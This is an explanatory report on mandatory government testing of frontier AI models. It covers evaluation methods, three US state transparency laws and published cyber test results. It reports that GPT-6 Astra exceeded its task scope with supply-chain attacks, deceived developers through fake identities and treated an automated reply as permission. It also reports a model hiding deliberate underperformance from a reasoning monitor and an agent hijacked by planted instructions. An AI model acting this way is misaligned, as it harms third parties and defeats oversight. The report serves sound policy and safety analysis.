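# Whether AI Regulation Should Require Developers to Submit Models for Government Evaluation

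## What does submitting a model for government evaluation involve?

In a government evaluation, a public body or experts acting for it test what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Developers in the United States and the United Kingdom take part by agreement, but in 2026 whether the law should require them to do so became a pressing question. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Only one government body outside the United States got access to test it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests and safeguards, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many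 well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers also disclosed during the year that their models had been involved in cyberattacks. Meanwhile, the American office that assesses such models had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and ran on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

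### The models and the testers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. The models that count as frontier change as more capable ones are released. The report's examples, from March 2025, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-3, and newer models have since overtaken both.

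"Most capable" is a poor legal test because a developer cannot know in advance whether it applies. Many laws and proposals therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments use compute as a stand-in for danger because people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Belfield put the emerging standard at 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times his figure for GPT-4, though the threshold varies from law to law.

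Three public bodies handle most of the testing, actual or proposed. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary announced the CAISI name (Carvao, 2025), and it was recently officially renamed CAISSI.

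According to the UK government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release. It does this by agreement with the companies. It is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) stressed, and it does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It is the only one of the three with legal powers over developers.

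### How an evaluation runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes the process in detail. Evaluators start with a specific path by which someone could come to harm, usually involving cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control (a system acting in ways its operators cannot limit or stop). NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as CAISI's focus, but not loss of control. Evaluators then work out how a model could contribute to the harm and who would be using it. If the concern is an amateur user, the test prompts should resemble what an amateur would write, and the AI Security Institute suggests taking them directly from recorded sessions between such users and AI systems.

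Evaluators then set the tasks. Written questions with a marking scheme take the least work. For cyber skills, the institute relies heavily on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model uses software tools to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts may also probe the model by hand. Uplift studies take the most work, because researchers must compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. Biology evaluations need stand-in tasks so that the test itself doesn't produce a weapon. For Astra, OpenAI took 411 mutations of a well-studied human protein, gave the model laboratory measurements for about half of them and had it predict the rest. Loss of control is even harder to test with a task, and one approach is to measure abilities that would help a model evade supervision. UK AISI tested how far Astra could control the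 content of its written reasoning, which monitors read.

The evaluators then run the model, ideally both with and without its safeguards, such as refusal training and input and output filters. The first test shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and the second shows what someone who had bypassed the safeguards could get. OpenAI's results for Astra show how much refusals can affect a score. The model scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, below OpenAI's expert benchmark of 80 per cent, but it had declined to answer many of them properly. If every such response is counted as correct, the score rises to 90 per cent. The true figure is somewhere in between, and testers need a version that does not refuse to answer if they are to measure it.

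Switching off refusals is one part of what evaluators call elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. They also rewrite prompts, adjust settings, attach software tools and sometimes train the model further on the subject being tested, because a determined attacker would do the same. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim it had brought out models' full capabilities, so a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the test is. Permissive testing also carries risks. The institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations, which it runs with open internet access and some filters disabled, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

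Scoring is easy when there is a flag to capture. For open-ended answers, the institute has a second language model mark the work against a rubric written by specialists, and checks its marking against human experts' scores. Evaluators compare a model's score with what people or earlier models achieve on the same tasks, because a raw score means little without a baseline. They may also give partial credit, which shows how close a model is to a threshold it has not crossed. With agents, checking only the final result can miss serious mistakes made along the way. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes such a mistake in the process.

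The last step is to report to the developer, preferably early enough for it to make changes. The institute writes its methods and a draft report before it gets the model, and it sorts its tests into tiers. Automated checks take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, manual testing takes another week or two, and full expert probing and human studies can take several more weeks. Developers have often allowed less time than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. UK AISI also had too little time with Astra to complete its tests of how easily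 people can monitor the model when it works as an agent.

Under the British and American agreements, a developer that receives a bad report decides for itself whether to strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch or launch as planned.

### What a developer can hand over

Submitting a model for government evaluation can mean anything from sending a document to giving testers access to the model's internals. What testers can conclude depends heavily on what the developer provides.

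Documents and test results are the least revealing form of submission. An evaluator who has them can check whether the developer's methods were sound and whether its conclusions follow, but not whether the tests would give the same results if repeated. In the most limited case, the developer gives only an assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested to METR, an independent testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

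API access, meaning use of the model through the developer's servers, lets the evaluator run its own tests. Testers who get only the public product run into usage limits and filters that obscure what the underlying model can do, and any danger they find has already reached customers. Even with access before release, querying the model covers only a small fraction of possible inputs, and it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

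Testing a model without its safeguards lets evaluators measure its dangerous capabilities separately from how well the safeguards work. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, alongside the version planned for release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI models with few or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. If evaluators may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), they can estimate what it would do if a customer or a thief retrained it.

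Access to internal reasoning helps an evaluator tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining or deliberately underperforming. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but customers typically see a summary at most. When UK AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of those summaries were missing, so a tester with ordinary access would have had little to read. Even the raw reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. When OpenAI instructed Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and hide that it was doing so, an automated monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Logs also help, because they let an evaluator see what a model did when no outsider was present, in the developer's own tests or in internal use by its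 staff.

By reading the source code for the software around a model, an evaluator can check that the safeguards a developer describes exist and that the system under test matches the one customers will use. This software supplies the model's tools, instructions and filters, and the same model can perform very differently in a different setup. Code without the weights is not a working model, so source code access supplements the other kinds of access but does not replace them.

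The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model itself. An evaluator who can work with them directly can watch the model's internal signals as it runs, look for patterns associated with lying, and alter or retrain the model in ways that no ordinary API permits. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods help to bring out dangerous capabilities that questioning misses entirely. This is also the access with the gravest security risk, because whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. But testers need not hold them. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and expose the internals through a special interface, or have the evaluators come to its premises. A duty to allow deep inspection is therefore a smaller thing than a duty to surrender the weights. (With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the worry disappears on the day of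 release.)

Legal texts tend to be vague about how much access evaluators should get. Under the EU code, outside evaluators are due "appropriate" access, but the term is not defined. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code to mean that simply querying a model with minimal information meets the standard of "best practice", limited access to its internals meets "the state of the art", and full access counts as "more innovative".

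### Five degrees of duty

How much a developer hands over is one matter, and how far the law can make it do so is another. The possible duties run from light to heavy:

1. Publish. The developer must put safety information before the public. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose first year is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, is mainly a law of this type.
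2. Give records on request. Officials can ask for internal material, such as unpublished test reports, and the developer must supply it. Nobody from outside touches the model.
3. Give access on demand. A regulator can require working access to a particular model when conditions laid down in law are met. The EU AI Act contains a power of this sort, and many models may never face it.
4. Undergo pre-release evaluation without a veto. Every model the law covers goes to government testers before launch. They can warn the company, and perhaps the public, but the company may still launch.
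5. Obtain approval. The developer may not release the model until a public body permits it.

Access on demand lets a regulator examine models occasionally, while pre-release evaluation makes this routine for every leading model. Requiring approval goes further by moving the decision to release from the company to the state. Someone can consistently support routine evaluation but oppose required approval, or support only access on demand. Belfield describes a progression in which companies first share their own results, independent bodies then test the models, and regulators eventually authorise release, but a country could stop at any point.

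Public argument seldom distinguishes mandatory testing from mandatory approval before deployment. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, written in May 2026, says that an order then under consideration at the White House would require approval before deployment, and a few paragraphs later says that it would make testing mandatory. President Trump adopted neither policy. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he signed a plan on 2 June for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The plan explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

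Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to go further. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Representative Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the model and to information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The bill is closer to approval than to the evaluation without a veto that Gottheimer seems to describe when he talks about officials "looking at these models before they're deployed".

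Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models and publish the findings, and independent evaluators would routinely review the models. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, but nothing in the reported outline has government testers running the model.

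Opinion polls also leave it unclear which rules people want. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. Someone who would be content with more published safety reports and someone who wants a licensing office could both have answered yes.

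## How does it differ from transparency and documentation duties?

A transparency law requires a developer to describe its model, while mandatory submission requires it to let officials use the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier models. These laws share most of their wording, and none requires a developer to submit a model for government testing.

### What the three state laws require

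California's SB 53 came first and covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the dangers of internal use. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent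 of outside evaluators' involvement. It can meet this reporting requirement with a system card that contains the same information.

Other information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. The state's records law doesn't give the public a right to see these filings. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, though its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts.

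New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's almost clause by clause, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. It also requires the agreement of the supervising office, part of the Department of Financial Services, for any change in the quarterly schedule, and lets that office write rules that add further reporting or publication duties.

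The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit requirement. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether the developer has followed its own framework and met the act's publication rules, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can make it read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes. State officials see less than the auditor. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act still allows redactions if they ask for the report itself.

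| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Confidential to the state | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
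| Audit | None | None | Annual, by an independent third party |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Duty to give the government the model | None | None | None |

The closest thing to a condition on release is a registration rule in New York and Illinois, which bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

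All three acts leave room for outside testing. Their definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone whose main purpose is to evaluate it, so a developer can choose to give testers access before release without triggering the duty to publish. Under these acts, regulators can't demand access, models don't have to undergo government testing before release, and no test result can stop a launch.

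### One claim, checked four ways

Suppose a developer writes in its system card that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer bases this claim on expert-written questions and a study in which volunteers planned laboratory work with and without the model.

An official who has only the public report can confirm that the developer published on time, that it set a threshold for biological risk in its framework, and that the reported score falls below that threshold. Biologists outside government can judge whether the tests seem hard enough. Neither the official nor the biologists can tell whether the score is right, or whether the developer left out another test with a worse result. Even a small omission can make a model look safer than the evidence supports, as would have happened if OpenAI had not mentioned Astra's refusals in its biology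 test.

The underlying records would include the raw answers, the marking sheets, the full list of tests and the messages staff sent each other about them. An official who had these could recalculate the score, see whether the developer had counted refusals as failures and check that it had tested the version it released. The official could also find out whether employees had objected to the claim, but couldn't learn from any records how the model would have answered a question nobody asked. None of the three acts gives officials a general right to these files. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years but doesn't say that state officials may request them, so the Attorney General would presumably have to seek them through a lawsuit.

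An auditor's opinion is narrower in scope. In Illinois, a qualified outsider will read the unredacted material and judge whether the developer carried out the biological assessment that its framework promised, applied its own threshold and reported the result. If the framework promised an easy test, and the developer gave that test and marked it honestly, the auditor should report that it complied, even though the model could still be dangerous. The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "materials" and does not mention running the model. An auditor might argue that it needs to run the model, but its task is to judge compliance.

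With access to the model, the government's own experts could ask it questions the developer had never seen, with its refusals switched off. If the model guided them through the difficult steps, the claim in the system card would be wrong, however thorough the documentation. The model's failure to do so would support the claim but not prove it.

Access to a model would not show what the developer knew when it wrote the system card, which can decide a legal case. All three acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A government test could show that a claim was false, but to punish the developer for a dishonest system card, a state would also need records or a witness to show that the developer had no good reason to believe the claim.

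### What disclosure does better

Disclosure is quick to set up. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and they could use system cards they would have written anyway. California needed an office to receive reports, but it did not need to recruit biologists with security clearances or build somewhere safe to run an unreleased model. New York and Illinois will charge developers the cost of administering their acts.

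Public disclosure also allows many more people to scrutinize a developer's work. Once a system card is public, a university laboratory, a reporter or a rival's engineers can spot a weak test or compare one company's thresholds with another's. They cannot do this with a government evaluation that goes to the developer in confidence.

Disclosure's biggest advantage is that it covers the company as well as the model. A tester can't learn by questioning a model whether a thief could copy its weights or whether a manager overruled the safety team. The state laws require frameworks to cover security, internal governance and incident response. They also cover internal use, which may begin months before a pre-release test. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use highly capable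 models to automate their own AI research, with little outside oversight. They divide what a company should disclose about this use into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A tester with access could measure capabilities and try to get round some of the mitigations, but would have to rely on the company's account or records for usage and governance. The researchers also find that developers have little guidance on what specific information to disclose, so the quarterly summaries could lack detail.

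The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument against giving a regulator the power to examine models, since the regulator can change its tests as the models change.

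### What the developer still controls

Under all three acts, the developer sets the thresholds, chooses the tests, writes up the results and decides what to redact. It must say what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It may redact to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Most of the interesting detail in a report on biological weapons could plausibly qualify on one of those grounds.

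SB 53 holds a developer to its framework, but the developer wrote the framework and can rewrite it. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Nothing in the law's text prevents a company from raising a threshold that its latest model has just crossed, as long as it explains the change afterwards. Holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" is harder to enforce than a commitment to run a particular study before every release. New York's requirement for detail may help, depending on how firmly the state enforces it.

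*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mainly criticizes the law's lack of verification. The group argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model and wrote before the law took effect, but the law's text supports its argument.

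Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's law had reduced the number of people eligible for protection. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else is apparently not covered, though California's general whistleblower law may still apply. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and far less for the leading developers.

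Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment with them. Because the analysis examined the law's wording, it doesn't show how companies have behaved.

### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026), describes the law as a way to collect evidence while legislators decide what else to do. The state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. A year on, the paper calls the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last. It says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure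 that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

The study is meant to guide officials who are putting such laws into practice. One contributor has since moved to California's emergency office, one to Anthropic and one, an adviser, to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the outcome. The contributors broadly support the approach, which makes their view that the verification is unfinished more telling. It is unfinished partly because the statute lets state offices receive reports, review incidents and go to court, but gives them no power to inspect anything.

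The incident rules also have a gap. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Such an event may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm seems to count only if it results from a catastrophic risk. When a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage, the incident could fall outside every category.

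It is hard to say yet whether the law has made developers more candid. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge. The emergency office's first report on the incidents it has reviewed is not due until January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

California has begun work on verification. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations, which employ private AI evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

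Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the station that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Illinois bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A government tester has no fee at stake, but as long as testing is voluntary it can lose access, because a developer that dislikes one report can decline to submit its next model.

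## What have government tests found, and how much can they show?

The most detailed results governments have published are about hacking. UK AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023 and spent much of 2026 building harder tests because models kept solving the old ones.

### Break-ins on simulated networks

The Last Ones is UK AISI's simulation of a company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag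 exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so UK AISI couldn't tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment. The institute then received a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

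UK AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend.

The Last Ones has no defenders, and its designers planted a route through it. UK AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. To solve it, a model had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the simulated company's research division. On 1 December, AISI's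 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

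Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and a Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's external machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

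### When a model exceeds its instructions

In September, UK AISI published a test of whether models would attack systems outside the scope of their task. The attack was a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with its cyber filters switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

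UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's tests had the opposite result. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be right, because a model can behave better across ordinary coding work and worse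 when a hard hacking task leads it to look for a workaround. From OpenAI's figures alone, readers would have thought the newer model was simply better behaved. It took a tester asking different questions to show that its behaviour may depend on the task.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI publishes little about what it finds in the unreleased models that developers submit. When CAISI announced its newest testing agreements in May 2026, the administration had not disclosed their details or said what controls might follow a bad result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. UK AISI's list of published work records two public exceptions from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

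CAISI has been much more open about Chinese open-weight models, which it can download and test without the developer's consent. It found that DeepSeek's earlier models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading American ones. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method estimates the chance that a model solves a task from the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means Opus had about three times the odds of solving any given task.

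CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek had reported scores level with models that were only two months old. The gap came from the choice of tests. When CAISI reran one of the tests DeepSeek had published, a set of science questions, it got the same result, which was within one percentage point of Opus 4.6. On a CAISI test that nobody outside the agency had seen, which requires rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and Opus scored 60. An American agency has an obvious interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which made it harder to pick tests that would make DeepSeek look bad.

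In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model at the time. CAISI (2026) published the assessment four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks. CAISI called the results preliminary, partly because its overall cyber score for K3 came from a single benchmark.

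### What developers did with the findings

Few public documents connect a government finding to a change in a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two areas where this happened. The first is the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product, and after the launch its experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an agent reads and follows planted instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI lists fixing such flaws among the benefits of the collaboration. The second area is joint testing of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI has described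 similar security work with Anthropic.

OpenAI has documented two cases of stronger safeguards, and neither involved a delayed release. Other changes may well have happened privately, since the institutes report to developers in confidence. One hint of this comes from DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government statement from December 2025. UK AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. The institute was working with companies on their safeguards during this time, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve them, and the statement doesn't separate the two influences.

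The decision to release GPT-6 Astra in 2026 remained largely with OpenAI. The company warned in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, the top level of risk in its safety framework. It based that warning on internal tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). UK AISI tested the model before release and found the supply-chain attacks, but OpenAI still released it. The release was not necessarily reckless, because the public version has filters designed to block such attacks and UK AISI had tested the model without them. OpenAI described independent findings of this kind in its system card, though Socket, a software security company, complained that the launch announcement left them out. UK AISI published its own figures on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

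### What ten attempts can prove

Many of the headline figures from these simulations come from about ten attempts, because a single run can take many hours. Ten attempts are often enough to show that a model can do something, but failure in all of them is weak evidence that it can't.

Suppose a model has the same probability of success, p, on every attempt, and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that would still be reasonably compatible with those failures, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

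p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about 26 per cent. After 100 straight failures, the limit is about 3 per cent. For large numbers of attempts, it is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000.

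A criminal can also try more than once. If a model's true success rate is 26 per cent, somebody who runs it ten times has a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A model that fails ten times in a laboratory could therefore still be very likely to succeed at least once for an attacker who tries ten times.

The table shows the same arithmetic for the published results, giving the range of true success rates consistent with each result at the 95 per cent level. Where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, only one limit needs to be calculated.

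| Model and test | Successes | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | At most 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

Completion rates alone don't show that the April version of Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. The average number of steps completed, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, is better evidence because it includes progress in unfinished runs. The apparent improvement in Mythos Preview from April to May could also be luck, based on The Last Ones alone. But the May version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, three times, so a real improvement is more likely. The result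 for GPT-6.2 Astra is much more certain, because a model that usually failed would almost never succeed 12 times in a row.

More attempts narrow these ranges, but only for the conditions tested. If a model fails ten times because the testers forgot to give it a tool, it will probably fail the next ninety times for the same reason. The testers would then have a precise estimate of how well the model performs without the tool.

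### Why failures prove less than successes

Test results depend heavily on a model's computing budget, which developers and testers measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes. UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In the tests behind the doubling estimates, the institute allowed only 2.5 million tokens and used simple software around the model so that it could compare new models with old ones. It says the cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate their limits.

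When a model completes every task in a test, its score shows only a minimum for its ability. Only six tasks in that set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the cap. UK AISI said its Zero Energy results were also a minimum, and thought the models' real abilities probably exceeded what it had measured.

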